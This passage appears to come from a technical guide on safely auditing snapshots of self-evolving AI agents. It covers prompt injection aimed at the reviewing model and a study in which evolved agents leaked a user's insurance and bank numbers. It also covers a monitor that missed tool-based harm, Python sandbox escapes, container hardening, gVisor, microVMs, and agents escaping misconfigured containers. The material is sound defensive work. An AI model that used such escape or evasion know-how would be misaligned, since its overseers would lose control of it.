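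A harness also leaves many decisions to the model. If a patch adds the sentence "finish the task without asking unnecessary questions" to an agent's prompt, one model may ask fewer questions, while another may stop asking for permission before it deletes files. The auditor cannot tell from the patch which will happen, and the behavior can change when a newer model replaces one that is no longer available.

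### Text aimed at the reviewer

A snapshot's prompts are instructions to a language model, and the reviewing model has to read them without following them. A comment or prompt could also be aimed at the reviewer, for instance by claiming that the change has already been approved. Among the skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious in *MalSkills*, attempts to override an agent's instructions were the second most common attack, after data theft. Those attacks target the agent that loads the skill, but a reviewing model reads the same kind of text and could also follow it.

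Removing comments slightly reduces the risk that instructions in the snapshot will influence the model reviewing it. The runner can parse a Python file and turn the syntax tree back into source code with `ast.unparse`, which drops the comments and keeps the program. Prompts and other strings have to stay because they affect what the agent does. A reviewing model with no tools, keys or write access can do little damage if it follows an instruction in the snapshot, though it can still return a false "clean" verdict.

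The runner can also limit how much depends on that verdict. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, detectors with a language model missed malicious skills mainly because they found something wrong but didn't block the skill, while detectors with fixed rules mainly failed to find the harmful part. A runner could therefore use the model only to list suspicious lines and leave the decision to ordinary code, which could, for example, send every snapshot with a finding to a person. The runner computes the capability list without a model, so messages in the snapshot written to persuade a model can't affect that check.

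### What no program analysis can decide

Even without a language model in the agent, no checker could answer every question about its code. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever send a file over the network. For any program P that makes no network connections, we could write a second program that runs P and then sends a file. The second program sends the file only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do this for every program.

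Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could examine every state a program might reach, but there are far too many states to do this in practice.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but an auditor can still settle particular cases, such as a short function that only adds two numbers. For harder programs, a checker will sometimes raise false alarms, miss problems or fail to give an answer.

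### A question that needs execution

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether evolution makes an agent less safe on later tasks. The agent is a simulated personal assistant that works with 89 files containing a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. Depending on the experiment, it can change its operating instructions, memory procedures or tools.

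Das and colleagues used 48 test sequences and three models. In each sequence, an agent first works through five ordinary tasks and may update itself after feedback. The researchers then freeze it and give it five new tasks that it can complete safely. A second agent, which runs on the same model but has never updated itself, gets the same new tasks.

In one sequence, the agent added a rule to always include full insurance numbers in benefits forms and similar paperwork. The user later asked for a casual note telling a friend about being late for dinner, with full background on the day's household admin. The agent included the insurance numbers and a bank account number in the note. The agent without the rule left them out. A careful reader might have considered the rule risky, but could only have guessed how the model would apply it to a message between friends.

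In the main results, the evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) and the agents that didn't evolve failed none. That contrast is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used an automated search that rewrote tasks to find cases where the evolved agent failed and its counterpart didn't. Across all the task versions tried in the search, the evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the others failed 833 (24.2%). This second comparison is less selective, and the evolved agents' failure rate is still eight percentage points higher. But the whole search was designed to find failures of evolved agents, so neither figure is an estimate of how often they fail in normal use.

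Failure rates also differed by model. In the main results, evolved agents failed 60.8% of the tests with Kimi K2.5, 40.8% with Grok 4.3 and 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model wrote its own updates, so the differences reflect both those updates and how the model behaved afterwards. Even with identical tasks, an agent may write a different update on another run, or none.

Reading an agent's reasoning while it runs gives more information than reading its code beforehand, but it also misses some harmful behavior. Das and colleagues' monitor read Kimi K2.5's written reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs, while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when it had changed its tools. In some of the tool cases, the reasoning looked harmless and the problem appeared only when the agent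 used the tool.

Zhou and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison for measuring whether an agent has improved, in which updated and frozen agents attempt held-out tasks under matched conditions. Neither comparison shows which edit caused a difference. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this would require two agents that differ only in that edit. An auditor who has the patches can try to build such a pair by undoing one patch, then run both versions on the same tasks, but later patches that depend on the undone one may no longer apply.

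## Restricted interpreters and WebAssembly

Comparing two versions of an agent means running both, so the auditor needs an isolation boundary, which limits what snapshot code can reach outside itself. The lightest boundaries work at the level of the programming language rather than the operating system. A restricted interpreter gives snapshot code only part of the language or its libraries. WebAssembly confines a complete interpreter to its own block of memory.

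Whether a restricted interpreter or WebAssembly is useful depends on what the snapshot needs from outside. An ADAS function may need only the model call, but a DGM agent needs a shell, the programs the shell starts, and often packages that contain compiled code.

### Removing functions from ordinary Python

In 2021 OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with a harness that runs a model's solutions. Before running each solution, the harness calls `reliability_guard`. This function can cap memory, and it disables functions that delete files, kill processes or start programs by replacing them with `None`, so calling one raises an error. In a code comment, OpenAI explains that the guard keeps generated code from interfering with the test, but warns that it "is NOT a security sandbox".

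Overwriting a function's name doesn't remove the function, and HumanEval's harness relies on this. The harness has to delete a temporary folder after each solution finishes, so it saves the deletion functions under other names before the guard runs. The original functions stay in the memory of the process that runs the solution. The unit tests and the code that reports whether they passed run in that same process, so the generated code shares memory with them.

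Any guard of this kind works only if no chain of references leads from something the snapshot can touch to something it must not reach. This is hard to ensure in Python because trusted and untrusted objects share one memory and a great many references connect them. An object refers to its class, for example, and a function refers to the module it came from. The guard's author has to find and block every such chain, because an attacker needs only one.

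A guard can still catch mistakes. The *Threat Model* for Hermetic, a current Python guard, calls it "not a security boundary" but recommends it for code that misbehaves without being malicious, such as a library that fetches a file from the network unasked. Hermetic reports which function the library tried to use. An auditor could run a guard like this inside a stronger sandbox to log what a snapshot's code tries to do.

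### The failure of pysandbox

Victor Stinner, a Python developer, spent three years trying to make this approach secure. His pysandbox, first released in June 2010, hid sensitive functions and attributes from untrusted code in the same interpreter. Stinner (2013) recounts in *The pysandbox project is broken* that the first vulnerability was found three months after the release, the second just after he had fixed the first, and more seven months later. In a 2013 security challenge, attackers found two more in less than a day.

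Each fix removed part of the language. By the end, sandboxed code couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, and Stinner thought pysandbox was unusable for anything much more complex than arithmetic. He had also dropped the time limit, because it couldn't interrupt long computations in Python's C code.

One of the last two vulnerabilities convinced Stinner that the design was wrong. It gave access to files through a function that has nothing to do with files. To rule out such flaws, somebody would have to check all the C code behind the language, and the two main directories of Python 3.4 alone held more than 126,000 lines. Exposing only a few harmless types doesn't help much either. *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016) quotes a later message in which Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of C behind the string type.

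Stinner concluded that the whole Python process has to run inside an external sandbox. The archived pysandbox README reads "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite". Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, replied in the same mailing-list thread that the only mechanisms he even remotely trusted were platform-level ones such as Linux containers.

PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, already had a sandbox closer to what Stinner wanted. It runs untrusted code in a subprocess that performs no input or output itself. The subprocess sends each input or output request through a pipe to a trusted program, which decides whether to carry it out. The code can use the whole language, and the trusted program only has to check the requests.

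### Rewriting the program before it runs

RestrictedPython, a tool from the Zope web framework, changes a program before Python executes it. Its `compile_restricted` function replaces Python's built-in `compile`, which turns source text into bytecode, the instructions that the interpreter executes. `compile_restricted` parses the source into a syntax tree, rejects some constructs and rewrites others. For example, it turns `report.title` into a call to a function named `_getattr_`, with the object and the attribute name as arguments. The application that runs the script supplies `_getattr_` and can use it to refuse access to the attribute. In an example from Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, this function checks permissions and the script gets only a short list of built-in functions.

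After RestrictedPython compiles the code, CPython, the standard Python implementation, runs the bytecode in the application's own process. Safety then depends on which functions and objects the application gives the code. RestrictedPython's documentation warns that restricted compilation is not sufficient as a sandbox, because all calls to libraries are still available. The project's front page, updated for version 8.2 in May 2026, describes it as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

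Zope has another layer for the chains of references. According to untrustedpython's *Untrusted interpreters*, it wraps outside objects in proxies that check every access. It also wraps the result of each access, unless that is a basic value such as a number, so it checks each step when a script follows references from object to object. But this type of interpreter may not limit resources, so a script could still loop forever or fill the memory.

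A newer project for AI agents, agex, combines a syntax-tree check with a list of permitted attributes. Its developers want to stop an agent from deleting files by accident, and they advise against using it instead of a virtual machine to run fully untrusted code. An archive of unreviewed snapshots is probably closer to fully untrusted code.

### Small interpreters built for the purpose

Another approach is to write a new interpreter without the dangerous functions. Starlark, a Python-like language, began at Google as a way to write build configurations. *Comparison to Alternatives*, by Pydantic, which makes Python tools, describes the Rust version, starlark-rust, as having no classes, exceptions or asynchronous code and, as far as the company knows, no file handling. The host would therefore have no file access to block, but an ADAS function that defines a class or catches an exception won't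 run until someone translates it into Starlark.

Hugging Face's agent library smolagents has a local executor that accepts much more of Python. It walks the syntax tree and carries out each operation itself, allows only listed imports, and caps the number of operations. However, the executor is written in Python and handles ordinary CPython objects in the application's process, so the chains of references remain. Hugging Face recommends stronger isolation for untrusted code.

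Monty, Pydantic's own interpreter, doesn't use CPython. It parses Python source, compiles it to its own bytecode and runs that on a virtual machine written in Rust. Unless the host allows it, the code can't read a file or an environment variable, open a network connection or start a process. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter has no such operations. When sandboxed code calls a function that the host has supplied, Monty pauses and passes the arguments to the host, which runs the function with its full authority and sends back the result.

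A restricted interpreter suits a snapshot whose only outside call is to a model. The runner supplies one function for that call and keeps the API key outside the interpreter. Mintlify's *Monty* includes a nearly identical example, an agent loop whose only outside call is to a host function named `call_llm`.

Pydantic has paid outsiders to attack Monty. *Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the first round, in April 2026, drew about 1.5 million requests, and that someone escaped in less than 48 hours through a memory bug. A second researcher found a weakness in the virtual file system. That fits a warning in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* (Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues, 2010) that a sandbox's standard library is hard to secure because it has to do things the sandboxed code is not allowed to do. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*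 reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which ran from the end of May until August. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 in November and labelled it stable. One round without an escape is encouraging, but the code is young and has changed a great deal since the first-round escape.

The company Prefect, which helped pay for the second round, noted that with an embedded interpreter "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic has since moved Monty into separate worker processes that start with an empty environment, so a crash no longer takes down the application. Code that escapes still runs in a process on the host with the application's privileges, so on an audit machine it could have access to the verdict files. An auditor who uses Monty for untrusted snapshots should put the workers in a container or on another machine.

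Some of Monty's default settings are also wrong for an audit. A worker can serve 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, and a worker compromised in one session could expose the later ones, so the auditor should set the limit to 1. Time and memory limits are off until the caller sets them. The execution clock stops while the code waits for the host, so a snapshot that calls the model repeatedly may use little of its time limit. Monty has a separate limit on the number of host calls, which would cap these calls and keep the model bill down.

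### A full interpreter in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that browsers and standalone programs called runtimes can execute. To use it for Python, a developer compiles CPython's C source into a WebAssembly module. The runtime gives the module a single array of bytes, called linear memory, and keeps every read and write inside it. With the usual 32-bit addresses, the array can't exceed 4 GiB, and the host can set a lower limit. The module has no instruction for making a system call. The only outside functions it can call are those on its import list, which the host has to supply.

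Running CPython in WebAssembly puts the C code that Stinner could not secure inside the sandbox. If a snapshot triggers a memory bug in CPython, it may corrupt its own interpreter, but it can't write to the runner's memory unless the WebAssembly runtime also has a bug. That leaves the auditor to check the runtime and the functions that the host supplies.

The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions, covering files, clocks and random numbers. A Python program under WASI can access only the directories and environment variables that the host shares with it. Almost all of the language works, but in Pydantic's tests with the Wasmtime runtime, trying to open a network socket, run a subprocess or start a thread raised an error. Packages written purely in Python work from a shared directory, but those with compiled C code must be built for WASI.

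Pyodide also compiles CPython to WebAssembly, but its developers made it for browsers. It offers almost all common libraries, and its Python code can run arbitrary JavaScript. On a server, isolation therefore depends on whatever restricts the JavaScript. In the setup Pydantic tested, that was Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system. Pydantic rates this setup's security as poor and notes that memory limits are hard to enforce in Deno. Pydantic sells a competing product, so an auditor may want a second opinion on the rating, but the access to JavaScript is part of Pyodide's design.

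A restricted interpreter can also run inside WebAssembly. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes compiling the Monty interpreter to WebAssembly, so that code that escaped the interpreter would still be inside the module.

### Two snapshots in each design

The table shows how an ADAS function and a DGM agent would fare. The times are Pydantic's measurements of how long it takes to get a new sandbox and one result from it. The HumanEval guard's time is for a plain Python subprocess, and Monty's assumes that a worker is already waiting.

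| Design | New sandbox | ADAS function | DGM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval guard | 30 ms | Runs, without a security boundary | Shell tool fails |
| RestrictedPython | not measured | Runs if its syntax and imports are allowed | Fails unless the host grants a real shell |
| starlark-rust | 1.3 ms | Usually needs translating | Needs translating and has no shell |
| Monty | 0.8 ms | Runs if it stays within the subset | No subprocesses or third-party packages |
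| CPython on WASI | 16 ms | Runs with a substitute model call | Shell tool fails |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | Runs with a substitute model call | Shell tool fails |

Pydantic took most of the measurements on one laptop, several of them only once. The WASI figure applies only to a module compiled in advance, and compiling from scratch takes about 340 ms. A personal blog, *WASM vs seccomp*, reports just under 10 ms for Wasmtime with a trivial program, so the 16 ms seems plausible.

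The differences in start-up time matter less for an audit than they appear to. Running 400 snapshots on 60 tasks each takes 24,000 sandboxes. Starting them one after another would take about 19 seconds with Monty, 6 minutes with WASI, 78 minutes with Docker (at 195 ms per container) and 18 hours with Pyodide. But if each run makes ten model calls of two seconds, the calls alone take 133 hours. Starting the Docker containers then adds about 1% to the total, which is worth accepting if Docker lets more snapshots run as they did before.

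The ADAS function suits several of these designs well, with some exceptions. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists syntax that Monty rejects before any code runs, including `yield`, `del` and the `@property` decorator, so the runner can first parse every function in the archive and count how many Monty accepts. Monty also lacks standard modules such as `string`, `enum` and `logging`. Willison (2026) found in *pydantic-monty investigation* that unsupported features generally produce clean errors, which makes them easy to recognise.

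Differences that don't cause an error are harder to notice. A Python class can define a `__bool__` method that decides whether its objects count as true or false. Suppose an evolved function uses such a class for answers, with an empty answer counting as false, and uses `if not answer` to decide whether to call the model again. Monty ignores `__bool__` and treats every such object as true, so the function returns the empty answer and gets a lower score, with no error in the log. Monty also words some error messages differently from CPython, so a function that includes one of these messages in its next prompt will send the model different text.

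To catch such cases, the auditor can run a sample of functions under both Monty and ordinary CPython in a stronger sandbox. If both runs replay the same recorded model replies, they should produce identical prompts, and the first prompt that differs shows where the interpreters diverge.

### Why the coding agent's failure tells the auditor nothing

Suppose the runner gives a DGM agent one of its original SWE-bench tasks under WASI, with a substitute for the model call. The model calls the agent's shell tool to run the project's tests. The tool fails to start a subprocess and returns the error text. The model sends a different command and gets the same error, and this repeats until the time runs out. The agent never gets a test result, and the task counts as failed.

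Every DGM agent that relies on its shell would score about zero, including the original agent and the best one. A snapshot would fail whether its record was accurate or forged. If a failure is equally likely whether or not the recorded score is correct, observing it doesn't change the auditor's estimate of how likely the score is to be correct.

The missing shell can also produce misleading findings about safety. If the agent tries to comply with a harmful request from the auditor, the subprocess error stops it, and a scorer that checks only for damage will record a safe result. The DGM's models sometimes invented output, and a model may do this more often in the audit, where every command fails, than it did during evolution. The auditor could then report a fault that the audit environment triggered.

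The capability list from the static check can prevent most of these runs. If a snapshot imports `subprocess` or needs a compiled package that the sandbox lacks, the runner can skip the snapshot and record it as unsupported by the environment, separately from the agent's own failures.

An auditor can give Monty's sandbox a host function that runs shell commands, but the function runs with the runner's full authority, so any command the model writes can reach the files and keys that the sandbox was supposed to protect. Pydantic promises only that sandboxed code can't reach anything beyond what the host gives it. Having the function send the commands to a container is safer, but then the container, not Monty, protects the host from them. Even then, the agent's own code needs its third-party packages, which Monty doesn't support.

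### Why rewriting the snapshot doesn't help

The auditor could also rewrite the agent to fit the sandbox, for example by replacing its shell with functions for reading files, searching them and running tests. The rewritten agent may work well, but it is a different program, and the recorded score, hash and place in the lineage apply only to the original. The prompts also have to change because they describe the tools, and a model with three functions may plan differently from one that can type any command.

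A rewrite can also remove the flaws the auditor is looking for. For example, a snapshot might contain a home-made archive unpacker that doesn't check file paths. If the sandbox can't access the files the unpacker needs, the auditor might replace it with a well-tested host function. The new version would then pass the safety test because the vulnerable code is gone. A language model doing the rewrite may fix such a flaw without mentioning it, or introduce another. Rice's theorem implies that no checker can confirm in every case that two programs behave the same, and matching results on some tasks are only partial evidence that they do.

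Replacing ADAS's fixed helper code with a version that passes model calls to the runner leaves the evolved function unchanged, provided that the model, its settings and the reply format stay the same. RestrictedPython alters the function mechanically, and the result should behave like the original as long as the host's guard functions allow each access. In both cases, the auditor should store the original text and the changes with the verdict.

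A restricted interpreter can still be useful for testing single parts of a coding agent. If a snapshot contains a function that decides whether a file path is allowed, and the function only handles text, the runner can execute it unchanged in Monty or under WASI with thousands of paths. The verdict covers only that function, so the auditor still needs another way to run the whole agent.

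## Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The isolation options that can run a complete coding agent differ mainly in which kernel handles the agent's system calls. Process sandboxes and containers use the host's kernel, while a virtual machine uses its own. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, falls between the two because an ordinary program handles most of the calls in place of the host's kernel.

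A boundary at this level also applies to every program the snapshot starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a filter in the agent's own code can inspect a command before it runs but can't monitor what the new process then does, so an approved program can start a forbidden one. For example, a rule against the download tool `curl` won't stop a Python script from fetching the same page.

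### What Linux can restrict

Linux has several separate mechanisms for restricting a process, and each leaves gaps that another has to fill.

Namespaces control what a process can see. A snapshot in its own process namespace can't list or stop the host's processes. A mount namespace determines which files it can see, and a new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside. But a snapshot confined by namespaces alone can still use all of the machine's memory.

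Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can contain. They can also slow down the group's disk access, but they don't cap the disk space it fills.

Capabilities divide the administrator's powers into about forty separate permissions, such as mounting a file system or changing a file's owner. A process can run as root, the administrator account, and still lack most of them.

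A seccomp filter is a list of rules that the kernel applies to each system call and its arguments to decide whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process. For a call that opens a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name and can't read the name stored there, so it can block all file opening but can't allow one folder and forbid another.

Landlock lets a process without administrator rights limit itself to certain folders and, on newer kernels, to certain network ports. Programs that the process starts inherit the limits and can't remove them. Landlock doesn't restrict memory use or hide other processes.

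A process sandbox applies some of these mechanisms to a program that otherwise uses the host's files. A container usually combines most of them and adds a separate file system from an image. Containers suit snapshots that need a particular version of Python and a long list of packages.

Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) write in *Firecracker* that, of these mechanisms, seccomp filters do the most to keep a container's code away from the host's kernel, but that stricter filters break more programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224. A coding agent may run almost any program, so its filter has to be permissive. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) report in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* that Docker's default filter blocked only 44 of about 350 system calls.

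### A container still runs on the host's kernel

The host's kernel enforces all of these restrictions, and it also carries out the roughly 300 system calls that a Docker container can still make. A serious bug in one of those calls may let a snapshot bypass every restriction at once.

Anjali and colleagues compare how two cloud providers handled this risk. Microsoft's Azure ran small programs from different customers in containers on one kernel, while Amazon gave each customer a separate virtual machine with the containers inside it. A kernel bug could therefore expose one customer's data to another on Azure but not on Amazon's service. An auditor who runs snapshots in plain containers beside the runner faces the same risk as Azure's customers.

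Docker Desktop on a Mac or Windows computer is a partial exception because it normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the host's, but any host folder the auditor mounts is still exposed to them.

### What the evolution systems do

Zhang and colleagues describe running the HyperAgents experiments in Docker containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time, memory and computing power, and "no general external network access". The public code appears to be more permissive. According to the documentation on Mintlify, it connects each container directly to the host's network so that the agent can reach the model providers, and mounts the local repository with write access.

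The two accounts may be compatible, since the documentation mentions environments that rely on a proxy for downloads. If the research machines could reach the internet only through a proxy, a container on their network would have had no general access either. An auditor who runs the same code on an ordinary computer won't have that protection.

The writable mount also weakens the separation between generations. When a snapshot edits the repository, it changes files on the host, which the loop later restores with `git reset --hard` and `git clean -fd`. These commands don't delete files that Git ignores or undo changes to Git's own settings, so a snapshot could leave something behind for the next generation, even though each generation gets a new container.

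Another page on Mintlify advises users to keep API keys in a Git-ignored `.env` file. This prevents accidental commits of the keys, but the snapshot can still read the file if it is in the mounted repository. The same page calls the sandbox "not a complete security boundary" and recommends a dedicated machine or virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.

The Mendel Gödel Machine uses read-only mounts, so an agent has to work on a copy inside the container, and that copy is deleted with the container. *Mendel Gödel Machine* asks for a new safety review before anyone gives such an agent writable storage outside the container. For an audit, read-only mounts and no network access are a better starting point than the settings in the public HyperAgents code.

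### One container launch, setting by setting

The command below starts one snapshot on one task. The numbers are examples that an auditor would adjust to the tasks.

```
docker run --detach --name run-00417 \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:exec,size=512m \
  --mount type=bind,source=/audit/runs/00417,target=/work \
  --network none \
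  --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g --cpus 2 \
  --pids-limit 256 \
  agent-image python /agent/run_task.py
```

**User.** Docker runs the program as root unless the image or the command names another user. This root has the same user number as root on the host, so a mistake in another setting does more damage. The user number 10001 should not belong to any account on the host. `--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability, and `no-new-privileges` stops programs such as `sudo` from giving the snapshot more rights. A snapshot that installs system packages may need to run as root. In that case, Docker can remap user numbers so that root inside the container is an ordinary user on the host, but the auditor may also have to restore a few capabilities.

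**Mounts.** The image's own files are read-only. The snapshot can write to `/work`, which holds a fresh copy of the task, and to `/tmp`, which is held in memory and disappears after the run. Docker doesn't let programs run from an in-memory folder by default, but the `exec` option allows it because compilers and test suites often need it. The folder behind `/work` is on the host's disk, and none of these settings limits its size, so the auditor should put it on a small separate volume. The folder should contain no answers, keys or files from other runs. After the run, the auditor should treat everything in it as untrusted, including configuration files that the auditor's own coding tools might load automatically.

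**Network.** With `--network none`, the snapshot can't contact the internet or services on the host. It also can't call its model until the runner provides a controlled channel.

**Memory and processor.** The snapshot gets 4 GB of memory and two processor cores. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` prevents the snapshot from using disk space as extra memory. If it exceeds the memory limit, the kernel kills one or more of its processes. The runner should record these kills separately from wrong answers, because a tight limit can lower a score.

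A faulty script can start copies of itself until the host can't start any other process. Limiting each container to 256 processes confines this failure to the script's own container.

`docker run` has no setting for a maximum running time, so the runner has to time the container itself and call `docker kill run-00417` when the limit is reached. Stopping the `docker run` command isn't enough, because the Docker service manages the container and may keep it running. The timer should also be outside the container, since a snapshot can stop any program inside that runs under the same account as the snapshot. The HyperAgents code allows up to five hours for an evaluation, which is probably far too long for a single task.

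A container configuration can set sensible limits and still leave important gaps. The examples in *Docker Configuration*, the manual for the agent-management program herdctl, run the container as an ordinary user with 2 GB of memory, half a processor core and a limit of 100 processes, but they also give it a standard network connection and a GitHub access token. These may be reasonable for an agent that works for its owner, but a container for auditing unreviewed code should have neither.

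### Settings that undo the boundary

Some container settings restore much of the host access that containers normally block. People often add these settings to fix an error, so the runner should check for them before each launch and refuse to start the container if it finds any.

| Setting | What the snapshot gains |
|---|---|
| `--privileged` | All capabilities and the host's devices, with no seccomp filter |
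| A mount of Docker's control socket | Control of the Docker service, which usually runs as root |
| `--network host` | The host's network, including services meant only for local programs |
| `--pid host` | A view of the host's processes |
| A writable mount of a host folder | The power to change files that the host may later run |
| `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` | System calls that the default filter blocks |

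Privileged mode and the control socket are especially tempting with coding agents, because some tasks involve building an image or starting containers. OpenHands, which makes a platform for coding agents, warns that both options weaken isolation or give the agent effective control of the host. The runner can start containers that are part of the test setup, but an agent that has to manage containers as part of its work needs a Docker service inside a stronger boundary. Docker's *Sandboxes* describes a commercial product that gives each agent a small virtual machine with a private Docker service.

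In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents prompted to escape from containers could do so if the containers had well-known configuration mistakes, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor runs ordinary container images but keeps the snapshot from making system calls directly to the host. Suppose the snapshot opens `/work/setup.py`. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, a program written in Go that acts as the snapshot's kernel. In the version that Anjali and colleagues studied, the Sentry couldn't open host files itself. It asked a second program, the Gofer, which opened the file and returned access to it. gVisor also has its own network code, so the host's kernel does less of that work.

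The Sentry supported 237 system calls and handled most of them internally. A seccomp filter allowed it to make only 53 different system calls to the host's kernel, or 68 if the user chose the host's faster network code. A snapshot would usually have to take control of the Sentry before it could exploit a bug in the host's kernel, and the bug would have to be reachable through one of those calls.

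gVisor is easy to add to an existing runner. Once the auditor has installed it, adding `--runtime=runsc` to the launch command above makes Docker use gVisor, and the other settings can mostly stay the same. The main drawback is compatibility. If a program needs a system call that the Sentry lacks, or relies on an unusual detail of Linux, it may fail under gVisor after working in an ordinary container.

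### MicroVMs

When a snapshot in a virtual machine opens `/work/setup.py`, the virtual machine's own (guest) kernel finds the file in its file system. If it needs data from the disk, it requests a numbered block from a virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, then reads that block from a large ordinary file. The host's kernel receives only a request for part of that file, not the name `setup.py`. The processor's virtualization features prevent the guest from accessing the host's memory.

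Conventional virtual machine monitors support many kinds of hardware. QEMU, a widely used one, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 virtual devices. Amazon built Firecracker for its Lambda service, which runs small programs for customers, and left out almost everything Lambda didn't need. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of Rust and only a few devices, chiefly a disk and a network card.

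Firecracker runs as a process on the host, and a companion program called the jailer confines that process in case a guest takes it over. The jailer gives the process its own namespaces, a nearly empty file system and a strict seccomp filter. Agache and colleagues list 24 system calls that the filter permits, while Anjali and colleagues counted 36 in version 0.19.1. Docker containers are allowed far more system calls than either count.

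Firecracker has no shared folders, because they would expose the host's file-system code to the guest. The runner therefore has to put the task on a disk image before the run. Afterwards, a second, empty virtual machine can read the disk to collect the output. The runner shouldn't mount the disk on the host, because the snapshot may have damaged its file system, and the host's kernel would then have to interpret the damaged data.

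Kata Containers saves the auditor some of this work. It accepts ordinary container images and commands but starts the container inside a small virtual machine run by QEMU, Firecracker or another monitor. With QEMU, it can also share folders, though this exposes more code on the host.

MicroVMs run most Linux software unchanged. Agache and colleagues found no programs that failed in a microVM, apart from those with special hardware requirements. When Amazon moved its Lambda customers to Firecracker, a change in processor settings altered the timing of some programs and exposed minor bugs in two libraries. An evolved agent with a timing bug could start to fail after such a move.

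### What each option still shares

| Boundary | Kernel that handles the snapshot's system calls | Still shared with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's | Kernel, hardware and often many files |
| Container | Host's | Kernel and hardware |
| gVisor | Mostly the Sentry | Parts of the kernel that gVisor uses, and hardware |
| MicroVM | Its own | Virtualization code, code behind the virtual devices, and hardware |
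| Separate computer | Its own | Network connection, if there is one |

One result from Anjali and colleagues seems to contradict this ordering. They ran processor, memory, network and file-writing workloads for ten minutes each and counted how many of the host kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran at least once. Ordinary processes used 63,163 lines. All three forms of isolation used more, with Firecracker at 77,392, containers at 90,595 and gVisor at 91,161.

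The count is a poor measure of risk because it covers only normal work. A hostile snapshot in a container can choose among about 300 system calls and pass them unusual arguments, whereas under gVisor it must first get past the Sentry. Agache and colleagues also cite a study in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. The count does show that both gVisor and Firecracker still rely on the host's kernel.

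The number of permitted system calls can also be misleading. Firecracker is allowed to call `ioctl`, which gives it access to KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. KVM has about 120,000 lines of code, and a serious bug there could let a guest reach the host.

Sharing a processor also creates a risk of side-channel attacks, in which one program infers another's data from indirect signs such as memory access times. For production use, Agache and colleagues recommend turning off hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs share one processor core, and preventing virtual machines from sharing files or identical pages of memory. These measures reduce performance somewhat. An auditor who keeps the keys and verdicts on a different computer has much less reason to worry about such attacks.

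NVIDIA's guidance recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. It requires limits on network access, on writing outside the workspace and on changing configuration files. The guidance is for developers who use coding agents and can approve unusual actions. In an audit of several hundred snapshots, nobody approves individual actions, so the case for a separate kernel is stronger.

### Start-up time, memory and slowdown

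Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts in under 125 ms and that one server can create up to 150 microVMs per second. Their boot-time tests measured the time until the guest kernel started its first process, before any Python code could run. With a production setup, a microVM took at least 150 ms. Pydantic's 195 ms for a Docker container includes the time to get a result from Python, so the figures don't show that Firecracker is faster, but they suggest that a microVM can start in roughly the same time as a container.

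The choice of guest kernel matters more. The standard Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took 900 ms longer to start than the minimal one, partly because it searched for devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Docker says only that its microVM sandboxes start "in seconds". They come with a complete development environment, so they have more to load.

Beyond the guest's own memory, Firecracker used about 3 MB per virtual machine and QEMU about 131 MB. Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that shares much of Firecracker's code, used 13 MB. For 100 virtual machines running at once, the overhead is 0.3 GB with Firecracker and 13.1 GB with QEMU. If each snapshot gets 4 GB, QEMU adds only about 3%.

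The slowdown depends on what the snapshot does. Agache and colleagues call Firecracker's processor overhead negligible, but they measured much slower disk reads. The server could make over 340,000 small random reads per second, while a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000. At those rates, a task that makes 100,000 such reads would spend 0.3 seconds on them outside Firecracker and 7.7 seconds inside. The guest keeps recently read files in memory, so repeated test runs should slow down less.

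Firecracker received network data at 15.6 gigabits per second, compared with 44.1 on the host. The difference hardly matters for an agent whose network traffic is text sent to and from a model. Anjali and colleagues also found that Firecracker added a noticeable network delay, but it would be negligible beside a model call that takes seconds.

gVisor was slower than Firecracker at managing memory and at streaming network data. Opening files is also likely to be slow, because each request may pass through two extra programs. A snapshot that installs packages or runs a large test suite opens thousands of small files and could slow down a lot, while one that mostly waits for the model would barely change.

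These measurements date from 2020. Both projects have changed since, and gVisor now intercepts system calls differently by default. An auditor can get more useful figures by timing about twenty of the actual tasks under each option.

### GPUs and nested virtualization

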